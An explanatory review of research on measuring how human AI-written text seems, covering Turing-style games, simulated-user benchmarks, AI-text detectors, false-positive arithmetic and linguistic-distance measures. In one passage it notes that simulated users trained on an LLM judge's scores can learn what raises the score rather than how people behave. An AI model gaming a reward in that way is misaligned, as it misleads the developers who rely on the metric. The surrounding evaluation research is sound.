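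When a model passes as human, some of the credit may belong to whoever wrote its prompt. Bergen suggests in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that models can appear human but are not so good at working out how to do it. The Finnish test offers some evidence that this is changing, because the researchers asked ChatGPT to write the prompt itself and added only the instruction about length.

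The games are a weak test of intelligence, because few judges tested knowledge or reasoning, and judges took ignorance as a sign that a partner was human. *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (2022) describes 25,650 Turing-like tests on three language tasks and three vision tasks. Success at imitation correlated only minimally with the usual measures of AI performance.

The games may understate the risk of deception in ordinary life. Every judge knew that a machine was present and spent the whole chat looking for it, while someone answering a stranger's message has no reason to look for one.

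### Models that play the user

Developers often test an assistant by having a second model play the customer, which is cheaper than hiring people. The test's reliability depends on how closely that model imitates a real customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 real people on 165 tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, wrote too much alike and rarely got frustrated, so assistants succeeded more often with them than with people.

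*MIRRORBENCH* (Hathidara, Yu and colleagues, 2026) scores simulated users on how human they sound, regardless of whether the assistant does its job. It starts from 795 real conversations in four public datasets. One model summarizes what the real user wanted and how they came across. The model under test then plays that user, while another model plays the assistant and follows the course of the original conversation.

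Three of the six scores measure vocabulary variety. The last column applies them to the message "no, no, not that one", with a window of three words and a sample of two because the message is so short.

| Measure | What it calculates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| MATTR | Share of distinct words in a window of 50 words, averaged as the window slides along the text | 0.89 |
| Yule's K | 10,000 × (Σf² − N) / N², where f is how often each word occurs and N is the number of words; higher means more repetition | 800 |
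| HD-D | Expected share of distinct words in a random sample of 42 words | 0.95 |

MirrorBench reports each result as the number of human standard deviations from the human average on the same dataset, so the best score is 0. All the general-purpose models had a less varied vocabulary than people on one dataset of short clarifying exchanges, but Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 had a more varied one on another dataset. A model that was exactly average in every conversation would also score 0, even though people vary. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) therefore compares whole distributions of behaviour on eight dimensions, using about 1,000 real dialogues.

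An LLM judge produces the other three scores. It rates how similar the simulated user is to the real one from 0 to 1, picks which of the two sounds more human, and classifies whether the simulated user seems realistic when seen alone. As a check, the judge also compares conversations with themselves, and should give a similarity near 1 and favour neither side. This can reveal a bias towards whichever conversation comes first, but not a bias towards long or polite messages, because the two sides are identical. It also doesn't show how similar two different people would seem, which is the standard Nieth and colleagues use.

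Hathidara and colleagues also use the self-comparisons to rescale the pairwise score:

(score − simulated self-comparison) / (human self-comparison − simulated self-comparison)

The scaled score is then limited to between 0 and 1. With a fair judge, both self-comparisons are about 0.5, so the formula divides by a number close to zero. If they are 0.50 for the simulated user and 0.51 for the human, a score of 0.49 becomes 0 and a score of 0.52 becomes 1, so the unscaled score is safer.

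The paper names Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 as the most human-like simulated users, but this ranking also needs care because Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge for the main results. In the paper's repeated runs, Claude scored lower than GPT-4o for similarity on all four datasets, with 0.45 against 0.55 on conversations from Chatbot Arena. Claude did better than GPT-4o in the pairwise choice, at 0.65 against 0.50, but as judge it may have been favouring its own style. The similarity score for one set of GPT-4o conversations ranged from about 0.45 to 0.81 depending on the judge, and GPT-4o itself gave the highest score.

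Human ratings correlated moderately with Claude's scores, at 0.61 to 0.70 for similarity and 0.53 to 0.67 for the pairwise choice. But each correlation covers conversations by a single simulated user, so the correlations are better evidence that Claude can judge individual conversations than that it can rank models.

Sounding human is also different from behaving like a particular user. When simulated users in one experiment received only a short topic instead of the full summary, Claude's pairwise score on one dataset rose from 0.62 to 0.84, while its similarity score fell from 0.21 to 0.19. In a similar case, a real user had asked whether Joe was faster than Mark, given that Mark was faster than Mary and Mary was faster than Joe. GPT-4o, given only the topic, asked whether Usain Bolt was faster than a cheetah.

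An LLM judge can find large differences between real user messages and simulated ones. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026), GPT-5 mini scored 998 real messages to chatbots and a model's reconstruction of each one. For resemblance to a user, the real messages averaged 4.07 and the reconstructions 2.94. The largest gap was in the pacing of information.

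Such scores become less trustworthy once developers train on them, because a model can learn what raises the score instead of how people behave. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) describes simulated users that were trained this way and then got the highest human-likeness scores from an LLM judge. The researchers also showed 360 people a user's earlier messages with one real and one generated reply, and asked which reply the user had written.

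## Using automated detectors as a measure

Detectors work in one of three ways. Some calculate how predictable a text is to a language model, and others are classifiers trained on labelled texts. The newest approach is to give a text to a general-purpose model and ask whether a human or a machine wrote it.

### Scores from a language model's probabilities

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, so it can also measure how predictable an existing text is. The usual measure is perplexity. For a text of T tokens,

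perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log q(x_t))

where q(x_t) is the probability that the model gives to the token x_t after processing everything before it. A perplexity of 10 means that the text is as hard to predict, on average, as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Machine text tends to have low perplexity because models mostly choose likely tokens.

Perplexity also depends on the subject, though. A person's recipe for boiled eggs may be much more predictable than a machine's story about a chess-playing walrus, particularly because the detector doesn't receive the prompt that specified the story's subject.

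DetectGPT, which Eric Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2023, gets around this by comparing a text with slightly altered copies of itself. Another model replaces a few words in each copy, and the detector calculates

d = log p(text) − average of log p(altered copy)

where p is the probability of the whole text. If a model chose the original words because they were likely, most replacements will be less likely, and d will be large. People choose words for other reasons, so replacing them lowers the probability less. Suppose that log p is −100 for a machine text and −112 on average for its copies, which makes d 12. For a human text with values of −130 and −132, d is only 2. This is called the curvature idea, because machine text tends to be at a peak of probability, where a step in any direction leads down.

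Scoring many copies is slow, and Fast-DetectGPT does without them. At each position it takes the log probability of the actual token, ℓ, and subtracts μ, the average log probability to expect if a model had picked the token. With ν as the variance of that log probability,

Fast-DetectGPT score = Σ(ℓ − μ) / √(Σν)

Binoculars uses a ratio instead:

B = average of [−log q(x_t)] / average of [−Σ p(v) × log q(v)]

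The numerator is the logarithm of the text's perplexity under one model, q. The denominator measures how unpredictable the choices of a closely related model, p, would be to q, summed over every token v in the vocabulary. An unusual subject raises both, so the ratio changes less than perplexity does. A low ratio suggests machine-generated text.

In a toy example of how the scores behave, a text has ten positions with only two possible tokens each, and both models give these tokens probabilities of 80% and 20%.

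| Text uses the likelier token | Perplexity | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times out of 10 | 1.25 | 1.58 | 0.45 |
| 8 times out of 10 | 1.65 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 times out of 10 | 2.50 | −2.37 | 1.83 |

Sampling at low temperatures moves machine text towards the top row of the table. If ten tokens were equally likely at every position, any text would have a perplexity of 10, which would look very human compared with the table's values, but a Binoculars ratio of exactly 1.

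The published threshold for Binoculars, about 0.85, applies only to one pair of models (Zhou and Zhan, 2026, *CrisisFake*). The choice of underlying model also affects a detector's performance. In *Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026), Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC on the same texts ranged from 0.73 with GPT-2 to 0.85 with a pair of Falcon models.

### Classifiers trained on labelled texts

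To build a classifier, developers collect human and machine texts and train a network to turn each one into a list of numbers, h, and then into a probability:

P(machine) = σ(w·h + b)

Here w gives each number a weight, b is a constant, and σ is the same function that reward models use. Training makes the correct labels as probable as possible. Nobody specifies which features should count, so the network may learn to rely on sentence rhythm, favourite words or an accidental pattern in how the developers assembled the texts.

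Pangram, a classifier of this kind, reached about 99% accuracy with its first training set, by its developer's account, but the company wanted far lower error rates. It ran the model over large collections of human writing, added the texts that the model wrongly flagged to the training set, and trained the model again. After several rounds, the false-positive rate was close to zero. The developers also shift the scores towards "human", which makes a flag stronger evidence but causes the classifier to miss some machine-generated texts.

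### Asking a general-purpose model

Someone who asks a language model who wrote a text can use its answer or ask for an estimate of the AI's share. With an open model, they can also compare the probabilities of the two possible answers, as Zhou and Zhan did:

score = P("AI") / [P("AI") + P("HUMAN")]

Until recently, automated detectors did not work well as a measure. The blogger n8programs tested language models as detectors on 100 examples in *AI Has an Eye for AI*. Three leading models from spring and summer 2025 were right 62% to 71% of the time, while GPT and Claude models passed 90% by early 2026.

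### Four detectors and a cap on false accusations

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) compared three commercial detectors with an open classifier that was built on the older language model RoBERTa and trained on GPT-2's output. They used 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles and 100 restaurant reviews. For every passage, GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a counterpart similar in content and length. The table gives the lowest and highest error rates across six genres and, for missed machine-written texts, across the four models as well.

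| Detector | Human passages flagged | Machine passages missed |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% to 0.8% | 0% to 2% |
| Originality.ai | 0% to 2.2% | 0% to 4.5% |
| GPTZero | 0% to 2.4% | 0% to 7% |
| RoBERTa | 31% to 78% | 0.5% to 51% |

These figures overstate the accuracy of all four detectors. For each genre, Jabarian and Imas chose the threshold that gave the largest gap between the detection rate and the false-positive rate on the same passages they used to report the results. Pangram's threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.000 for novels, which nobody could have known in advance. But Pangram still made almost no errors on medium and long passages when they set the thresholds without regard to the results.

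Jabarian and Imas propose a policy cap, which is the highest false-positive rate the user will accept. The user sets the cap, adjusts each detector's threshold to meet it on relevant human texts, and then compares detection rates. In the invented example near the start of this report, a cap of 1% would rule out the thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5 and leave 0.9, at which the detector finds only half of the machine texts. With a cap of 0.5%, Pangram was the only one of the four real detectors that still found AI text reliably.

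Testing whether a detector meets a strict cap on false positives takes many human-written texts. If it wrongly flags one of 100 human-written restaurant reviews, its measured false positive rate is 1%, already above a 0.5% cap. Showing with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.5% takes about 600 such texts with no false positives.

### Frontier models against trained detectors

*Frontier models need only one text* (Atrey Desai and colleagues, December 2026) compared leading general-purpose models with trained detectors on 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets, including student essays, peer reviews, news, fiction and web text. Each general-purpose model received one document at a time, with no web access or examples. The prompt asked it to list its observations with quotations, explain its reasoning, and estimate the share of the text written by AI, from 0 to 1. Documents with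 an estimate of at least 0.5 counted as AI-written.

Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts. Of 9,687 English texts written by people, Carbon wrongly flagged one and Pangram none, a difference too small to rank them. GPT-6.1 Sol did about as well overall and cost $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with $376 for Pangram at its standard price.

Models may have trained on these public datasets, so the team also tested newer texts. On 200 stories from after the models' training cutoffs, accuracy was at most 3.4 points lower than on the older fiction. On 1,000 news articles from after the models' release, frontier models' labels matched Pangram's 93% to 98% of the time. The news test is weaker because nobody knows who wrote the articles. Carbon flagged 0.5% of the articles that Pangram labeled human, and either could be wrong.

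The team also gave 72 models from 13 labs a sample of 860 documents and asked each model about both the ideas and the prose. GPT-4o, from 2024, got both right 27% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. GPT-5.2, from 2025, reached 59%, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 91%. Among the 61 models with a score on a general index of capabilities, the correlation between that score and accuracy was 0.94. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, reached 63%.

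One of the twelve authors, Bradley Emi, works at Pangram Labs. Another works at Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, and a third, Rishanth Rajendhran, is the first author of the work on IdeaLens, a detector of AI ideas that was also tested. People with a stake in three of the systems thus helped run the test. The main finding does little to promote Pangram, since a general-purpose model matched it at a fraction of the price, but an independent repeat would still be useful.

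### Prose and ideas

The team defined a document's ideas as what its author decided to say, such as its claims, events and organization, and its prose as the words used to say it. Models judged the ideas and the prose separately. The table shows how often the models were right on the sample of 860 documents.

| Ideas and prose | Prose: Fable 5.2 | Prose: Carbon | Prose: Pangram 4.1 | Ideas: Fable 5.2 | Ideas: Carbon | Ideas: IdeaLens |
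|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both human | 100.0% | 99.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| AI ideas, human prose | 100.0% | 100.0% | 96.0% | 98.0% | 62.0% | 68.0% |
| Both AI | 96.5% | 96.5% | 96.5% | 89.2% | 93.7% | 83.8% |
| Human ideas, AI prose | 81.2% | 78.6% | not scored | 99.3% | 98.0% | 93.4% |

One test story, about a lantern that learns a lesson from a firefly, comes from a dataset in which people wrote up a model's ideas in their own words. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed the ideas to an AI, because of the stock choices and stated moral, and the prose to a person, because of slips such as "mistook greatness with size". The sample probably contains only about 50 such stories, since every score on them is a multiple of 2%. Carbon's 62% and IdeaLens's 68% are therefore only about three stories apart.

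The weakest results for prose are on human writing that an AI had rewritten or polished, where even Fable 5.2 missed almost a fifth. Some of these misses are debatable, because any text that had passed through a language model counted as AI prose, and in the lightest edits from one dataset, the model had changed a median of only 2% of the words. Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only when the editing passes a certain threshold, so the team did not score it on this group. Its average for prose therefore leaves out the hardest cases, and only the other three rows allow a fair comparison with Pangram.

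### Naming the model and the person

Frontier models can often identify which company's model wrote a text. In one test, 34 models from 11 labs wrote stories, news articles and op-eds, some from prompts in StoryScope, a collection of AI-written fiction. Opus 5.5 named the right lab for 98% of the texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for only 20% of the rest. Opus 5.5 and two other strong models attributed nearly all texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Claude. This would fit Anthropic's report that Moonshot trained models on Claude's output. The models' explanations mention the same dry wit in Kimi K3's and Claude's writing.

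The same models could sometimes name a human author. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 55% of 15,136 anonymous reviews for a 2020 machine-learning conference, although the reviews had never been public. It also identified who wrote every recent story by an author with more than 10,000 ratings on the book site Goodreads, but only 4% of the stories by authors without a profile there.

If the human baseline includes a famous novelist's story, a frontier model may label it "human" because it recognizes the novelist, in which case the label is no evidence of how human the prose is. Before using such a model as a detector, researchers can ask it to name the author of each human text and separately analyse the texts whose authors it names correctly.

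### Disaster posts and altered texts

Open detectors failed almost completely in an experiment by Zhou and Zhan, who had a small language model proofread 3,000 real social media posts about nine disasters, such as Hurricane Harvey. A version of the same model, adapted to this kind of writing, then wrote a new post from the facts in each original. Each new post also had a second version with added fear, sadness, anger or hope. The original and proofread posts counted as human-written, and the rest as machine-written.

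Zhou and Zhan tried Fast-DetectGPT, Binoculars and direct questions to language models in 14 combinations, with AUROCs from 0.40 to 0.52. They then used separate posts to set thresholds meant to flag at most 5% of human posts. The best combination caught 3.6% of the machine posts and flagged 5.5% of the human ones.

The posts contained very little evidence of whether a human or a machine wrote them. One original began "82 killed as 7.2-magnitude earthquake hits Philippines", which can be phrased in only a few ways. In 7% of cases the proofread human post and the machine post were identical, so no detector could have labelled both correctly.

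Training on disaster posts raised one detector's AUROC from 0.52 to 0.82, but much of the gain may have come from flaws in the data. A classifier that used only seven surface features, including hashtags, link markers and length, reached an AUROC of 0.78 when distinguishing original posts from the plain machine versions. When the researchers removed such markers, the trained detector's AUROC on the same task fell from 0.73 to 0.59.

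Zhou and Zhan did not test Pangram or any frontier model, and the models they questioned were small. In Jabarian and Imas's study, Pangram largely kept its accuracy on passages under 50 words. The chance-level results of open detectors on disaster posts therefore don't show that the posts are indistinguishable from human-written ones, or that the best detectors would fail on them.

Small changes to human texts can also cause false positives. Shill and Nandi set the thresholds of nine open detectors so that each flagged about 1% of human texts, then altered the texts, sometimes in ways a reader could not see. In the worst cases, a detector flagged every altered human text. One detector's AUROC seemed to improve from 0.75 to nearly 1 when only the machine texts contained the alteration, but it fell to 0.58 when the human texts contained it too. A fair test must therefore treat both sets the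 same way, including any file format conversion.

Length also had a large effect. At the same threshold, an open classifier called RADAR flagged 61% of human texts cut to 50 words. Fast-DetectGPT still flagged only 1% of these texts, but its detection rate dropped from 72% to 32%.

People can also alter machine text to make detectors miss it more often, so a detection rate measured on unaltered text may overstate how often detectors catch text from writers who want to hide their use of AI.

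### Writers whose first language is not English

The 2023 test described earlier, in which seven detectors flagged most essays by non-native English speakers, made many people distrust detectors. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reprints the study, which also suggests why this happened. The same detectors were almost perfect on essays by American eighth-graders. The non-native essays that all seven flagged had lower perplexity than the others, and when ChatGPT simplified the vocabulary of the American essays, the detectors flagged more of them. People with a smaller English vocabulary tend to choose more predictable words, which a detector based on perplexity can easily mistake for machine-generated text.

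Detectors have changed since then. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) notes that Turnitin, which sells a detector to schools, reported a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts below its 300-word minimum. The paper raises a similar concern about autistic writers, but the evidence for it is still anecdotal.

Pangram reports that its detector flags none of the 91 non-native essays from the 2023 test. That is encouraging, but the true false positive rate could still be about 3%. The essays have also been public for years, and Pangram itself warns that developers can easily train on a public benchmark.

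Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 open detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native writers. Wordvice, an editing company that employs one of the three, supplied 135,389 manuscripts, each with a version that a native speaker had edited. The table shows how often some of the detectors flagged manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, nearly all of them from before ChatGPT's release.

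| Detector | Original flagged | Edited version flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| MAGE, a classifier | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| Log-rank, based on how likely each word is | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Editing by a native speaker lowered MAGE's false-positive rate but raised Fast-DetectGPT's, which suggests that non-native phrasing is not the main problem. The study had no manuscripts by native speakers, so it cannot show whether these detectors misclassify non-native writers more often or academic prose in general. It also had no machine texts, and a detector that never flagged anything would match Binoculars's 0% rate. On the disaster posts, Binoculars at its published threshold caught only 1.8% of the machine texts.

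The old result therefore holds for the detectors of its time, but it doesn't show that every current detector is biased in the same way. A better test of a current detector would use new, unpublished essays by native and non-native writers on the same assignment.

### How many flags are wrong

Suppose an editor checks 1,000 texts, 100 of which are AI-written, with a detector that catches 97% of AI texts. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector correctly flags 97 AI texts but also flags 9 of the 900 human texts, so 9 of its 106 flags are wrong. At a rate of 0.01%, it would wrongly flag about one human text in every eleven batches of this size.

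If π is the share of AI texts in the batch, the share of flags that are wrong is

(1 − π) × FPR / [π × DR + (1 − π) × FPR]

where DR is the detection rate and FPR is the false-positive rate. The table applies this to the editor's batch and to one with far fewer AI texts.

| AI texts per 1,000 | False-positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
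| 100 | 1% | 97 | 9 | 8.5% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 97 | 0.09 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 51% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 9.7 | 0.1 | 1% |

The editor still has to know which row applies. Carbon's rate of 0.01% comes from one error in 9,687 texts, so the true rate could be as high as 0.06% for such texts, and higher for other kinds.

The same arithmetic can also correct an estimate of how common AI text is. If a detector flags a share f of all texts, the estimated share that are AI-written is

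(f − FPR) / (DR − FPR)

With 106 flags in 1,000, this gives (0.106 − 0.01) / (0.97 − 0.01), or 10%, which is the right answer. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) used a more elaborate version of this correction on 5.1 million web pages. They estimated false positive rates from pages older than ChatGPT, separately by language, length and type of site. An open version of Pangram produced fewer false positives than Binoculars on .gov and .edu sites, but more on .com sites. After the correction, they estimated that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that an AI had written or edited. An estimate like this can be accurate even if the detector misclassifies many individual texts, as long as the error rates are right.

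### Why a detector is a poor scale of human-likeness

A detection rate doesn't measure how different machine and human text seem to readers. Pangram detected all 4,000 novel excerpts that four models wrote for Jabarian and Imas. The models therefore tie on this measure, even if readers would find one model's writing much more natural than the rest.

Using the scores instead of the verdicts doesn't solve the problem. Training rewards a classifier for confidence in the correct label, so most machine texts score close to 1, however well they read. The same score can also mean different things in different genres, as Pangram's thresholds of 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.000 for novels show. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) cautions that a percentage from a detector is only the detector's output, not an established proportion of AI text.

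Detectors may also rely on features that readers wouldn't notice or care about. The explanations that Desai's team collected link curly quotation marks to GPT, spaces around dashes to Claude, and a mix of curly and straight quotation marks to Gemini. These are good clues to the source, but few readers would find a story less human because it mixes curly and straight apostrophes.

A model's explanations may not reveal which cues it used, either. For 9.5% of the fully human texts, Opus 5.5 argued that a date showed the text was older than language models. When it made this argument about human writing that an AI had reworked, its accuracy on the prose fell from 80% to 35%. But when the researchers changed every year mentioned in 190 documents to 2026, at most four of its verdicts on prose or on ideas changed, no more than when they reran the same prompt.

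A low detection rate is just as hard to interpret. Pangram failed to flag most of the abstracts that Muse-Glimmer had rewritten. This could be because the model writes more like a person, or because Pangram's developers trained it on too little of that model's writing. Human readers, or a detector that doesn't depend on examples from particular models, could help decide between these explanations.

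Detection rates are more useful for comparing models when they are well away from 0% and 100%, as some were when Epoch AI had models imitate particular authors. They can also be used to compare a base model with its post-trained version. Either comparison should use the same prompts and human texts for every model, with each detector's threshold set to the same false-positive rate on those human texts. It should also include detectors that work in different ways, because a ranking that appears with Pangram but not with Binoculars or a frontier model may reflect Pangram's training more than the writing.

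## Measuring distance from human writing with linguistic features

Researchers measure how much and in what ways a model's writing differs from human writing by counting linguistic features, such as pronouns and contractions, in a set of machine texts and a set of human texts, then calculating the distance between the two sets.

### From a text to a list of rates

The most widely used features come from the linguist Douglas Biber. Biber first counted them by hand and started writing software to count them in 1983, as he recalls in *Multi-Dimensional analysis* (2014). The program used for his 1988 book on speech and writing counted 67 features. The table shows counts for four of them in two invented ten-word sentences.

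| Feature | "I don't know why she left, but I'm still angry." | "Fearing further deterioration of the bridge, engineers recommended immediate evacuation." |
|---|---|---|
| Personal pronouns | 3 | 0 |
| Contractions | 2 | 0 |
| Nominalizations (nouns formed from verbs or adjectives) | 0 | 2 |
| Present participial clauses ("Fearing …") | 0 | 1 |

Dividing each count by the number of words gives a rate that can be compared across texts of different lengths. Ten words are far too few for a stable rate, so Nieth and colleagues, who use Biber's features, work with passages of about 400 words.

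Some features are more common than others, so researchers also put the rates on one scale. They subtract the human average for the register from each rate and divide the result by the human standard deviation. If human texts average 20 contractions per 1,000 words with a standard deviation of 5, a text with 30 gets a score of 2. Each text gets 67 scores, one for each feature.

Biber then used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups measurements which rise and fall together. Each group forms a dimension, and a feature's loading, from −1 to 1, shows how closely it follows that dimension. On the first dimension, contractions have a loading of 0.90, first-person pronouns 0.74 and nouns −0.80. Conversation falls towards the positive end and dense informational prose towards the negative end. In *Textual dimensions in speech and writing* (2012), the online version of a chapter from the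 1988 book, Biber assumes that features which occur together share a communicative function. The counts establish only which features occur together, so the function assigned to them is an interpretation.

Nearly all later studies of this kind, including those of other languages, have found a similar first dimension, from oral to literate. Most other dimensions depend on which features and texts the researchers used. In Somali, for instance, one dimension separates personal letters from all other texts. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) applies six dimensions to English and eight to Czech.

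### The distance between two sets

Comparing averages would miss a lack of variety. Many researchers therefore use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares every text with every other:

MMD² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are human texts, y and y′ are machine texts, and E is the average over all pairs. The function k measures how similar two texts are. A common choice is

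k = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

where d is the distance between the two lists of scores and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Identical texts have a similarity of 1, and very different ones have a similarity close to 0.

Suppose two human texts score 0 and 2 on a single feature, two machine texts both score 1, and σ is 1. Each average below includes pairs that match a text with itself.

| Pairs | Similarities | Average |
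|---|---|---|
| Human with human | 1, 0.135, 0.135, 1 | 0.568 |
| Machine with machine | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Human with machine | 0.607 four times | 0.607 |

MMD² is 0.568 + 1 − 2 × 0.607, or about 0.35. Both sets average 1, so comparing their averages would show no difference, but MMD² is above 0 because the machine texts lack the variety of the human texts. If the machine texts had also scored 0 and 2, MMD² would be 0.

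The result depends on σ. With σ at 10, all four texts count as nearly identical and MMD² falls to 0.00007. Researchers usually set σ to the median distance between texts. Two results are comparable only if they use the same σ.

The human-to-human distance that serves as the yardstick depends on the number of texts. If two human sets have n texts each and two different human texts have an average similarity of K, the expected MMD² between the sets is

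2 × (1 − K) / n

With K at 0.6, this is 0.016 for sets of 50 texts and 0.0013 for sets of 600, so the yardstick must come from sets of the same size as the model's.

### Seven models in five registers

In May 2026 Nieth and colleagues applied this measure to seven open post-trained models, using sets of 600 texts. They gave each model the circumstances of a human text, such as its topic or the ages and relationship of the speakers, but not its wording. The model therefore had to infer what language suited the situation.

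The table shows which models' texts were closest to human texts in each register. The last column gives the results of a separate test, in which a simple classifier used the 67 features to tell human texts from those of all seven models.

| Register | Human texts | Closest models | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Transcripts of recorded speech | Qwen 3 | 98.8% |
| Academic writing | Introductions to computational linguistics papers | Apertus 70B | 95.1% |
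| Instructions | wikiHow articles | Apertus 70B | 92.0% |
| Fiction | Stories from a Reddit forum | Qwen 3 | 92.3% |
| News | BBC articles | Qwen 3 | 95.4% |

The upper limit for the distance between two human sets was about 0.0025, and every model's distance was well above it in every register. The gap was widest for conversation. Part of that gap may reflect the task, because real speech contains false starts and unfinished sentences that a model asked to "write a conversation" might well leave out.

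The largest model available doesn't necessarily write most like a person. In three registers, the two Qwen models, which have 8 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), came closer to human writing than both 70-billion-parameter models. These models differ in much more than size, so the result doesn't show that enlarging a given model would make no difference.

Models from the same family wrote in similar ways even when their sizes differed greatly. Nieth and colleagues suggest that the amount of post-training may matter, because Apertus was post-trained on about 4 million examples and Llama 3.3 on over 10 million. This is a guess based on two models, though it fits Alex Reinhart and colleagues' comparison of base and post-trained models.

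Because the features have names, researchers can also see which ones produce the distance. All seven models used longer words than people in every register. With few exceptions, they also used more nominalizations, more present participial clauses and fewer past-tense verbs. In one example, the models and a Reddit user each wrote a story about a Jeep that keeps turning up in a rooftop office. Gemma 12B's excerpt has ten adjectives before nouns, compared with two in the person's. The Qwen narrator is "rubbing my temples" by the first line, and the Llama narrator "rubbed my temples" in the second. Qwen's phrase counts as a participial clause, but none of the features would record that both models used the same gesture.

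The models' texts also varied less than people's in most cases, but varied more in conversation. Showing a model up to three human examples usually helped only a little. Rewording the prompt for conversations changed the distances but not the ranking of the models.

Nieth and colleagues have published their prompts, human samples and values of σ, so anyone can add a model to the comparison by generating texts from the same prompts.

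### MAUVE and the use of embeddings

Researchers who don't want to choose features can use an embedding, a long list of numbers that a language model computes from a text. Similar texts get similar embeddings. *MAUVE* (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) introduced a measure that clusters the embeddings of human and machine texts and finds what share of each set is in each cluster.

Call the human shares P and the machine shares Q. A model can write texts that people wouldn't write, or fail to write texts that people do write. KL, the divergence used in preference training, can measure either error, but it is infinite if one set has texts in a cluster where the other has none. MAUVE avoids this by comparing both sets with a mixture of the two, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q. For every λ between 0 and 1, it plots a point with the coordinates

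exp(−c × KL(Q ‖ R)) and exp(−c × KL(P ‖ R))

where c is a scaling constant. The score is the area under the resulting curve. It is 1 if the shares match and approaches 0 as they diverge.

Suppose the human texts are split evenly between two clusters and the machine texts are all in one of them. The MAUVE score is 0.89 with the scaling constant c at 1 and 0.28 with c at 5, so a score is hard to interpret without its settings.

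In the original tests, larger versions of GPT-2 and of Grover, a 2019 model that writes news, generally scored closer to human text. That doesn't contradict the result for the seven newer models. Pillutla and colleagues compared different sizes within each model family, so the models differed much less in other ways.

Researchers still use MAUVE, notably for diffusion language models and related designs, which refine a whole text from noise instead of writing it one token at a time. Researchers usually cannot calculate the exact probability that such a model assigns to a text, so they cannot use the standard test of how well it predicts human writing. They can still use MAUVE to compare samples of its output with human writing. *ELF* (2026), for example, reports a MAUVE score of 0.83 for one of these models.

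Recent work has found several weaknesses in the measure:

- **Sample size.** Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026), in *SOL*, found that the score for a single model had not settled even with 5,000 texts.
- **Position.** The usual embedding comes from the end of the text. In the same study, MAUVE failed to register random words inserted near the beginning.
- **Length.** In *GEMCo* (2026), researchers split real counselling messages into a short half and a long half. The two halves scored only 0.06 against each other, although people had written both.
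- **Embedding model.** *ACTG-ARL* (2025) shows that weak embedding models can inflate the score. Some common ones also ignore everything after the first 75 to 256 tokens.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such measures can detect incoherent writing in *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation*. They damaged human passages in nine ways, such as adding contradictions, and also made harmless paraphrases. With GPT-2 embeddings, MAUVE's underlying distance did not separate the contradictions from the paraphrases, rising by 27.6 standard deviations of ordinary human-to-human variation for the former and 27.3 for the latter.

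They then tried different combinations of embeddings and distances. MMD with GPT-2 embeddings detected three of the nine kinds of damage. MAUVE's distance detected all nine when the embeddings came from a recent, much larger model with a prompt about coherence. The choice of embedding therefore matters more than the choice of distance. Another drawback of embeddings, which Nieth and colleagues point out, is that their numbers have no names, so a poor score doesn't show what is wrong with the writing.

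### Features that hold up elsewhere

A feature that separates human-written from machine-generated news may be useless for fiction or for newer models. In *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection*, El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026) looked for features that work across domains and models. They trained a simple classifier on 284 features of texts by 30 models in ten domains, including news, reviews and stories, then removed groups of features to see how the results changed.

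The results are in macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for human and machine texts. The last column covers texts from four domains and two models, GPT-4 and GPT-5.6-sol, that were absent from the training data.

| Features used | Familiar models and domains | New models and domains |
|---|---|---|
| All 284 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| All except lexical richness | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Lexical richness only | 0.78 | 0.89 |

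Only three of the 284 features measure lexical richness, or how varied a text's vocabulary is. On new material, the classifier did better with those three alone than with all 284. From the other features, it had apparently learned patterns specific to particular models and domains, which did not hold elsewhere. Removing the features for word forms, such as tense and number, raised the score on new material by nearly three points.

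The full classifier was much less reliable when El Attar and colleagues held out one domain and one model family at a time. Its average macro-F1 was 0.60.

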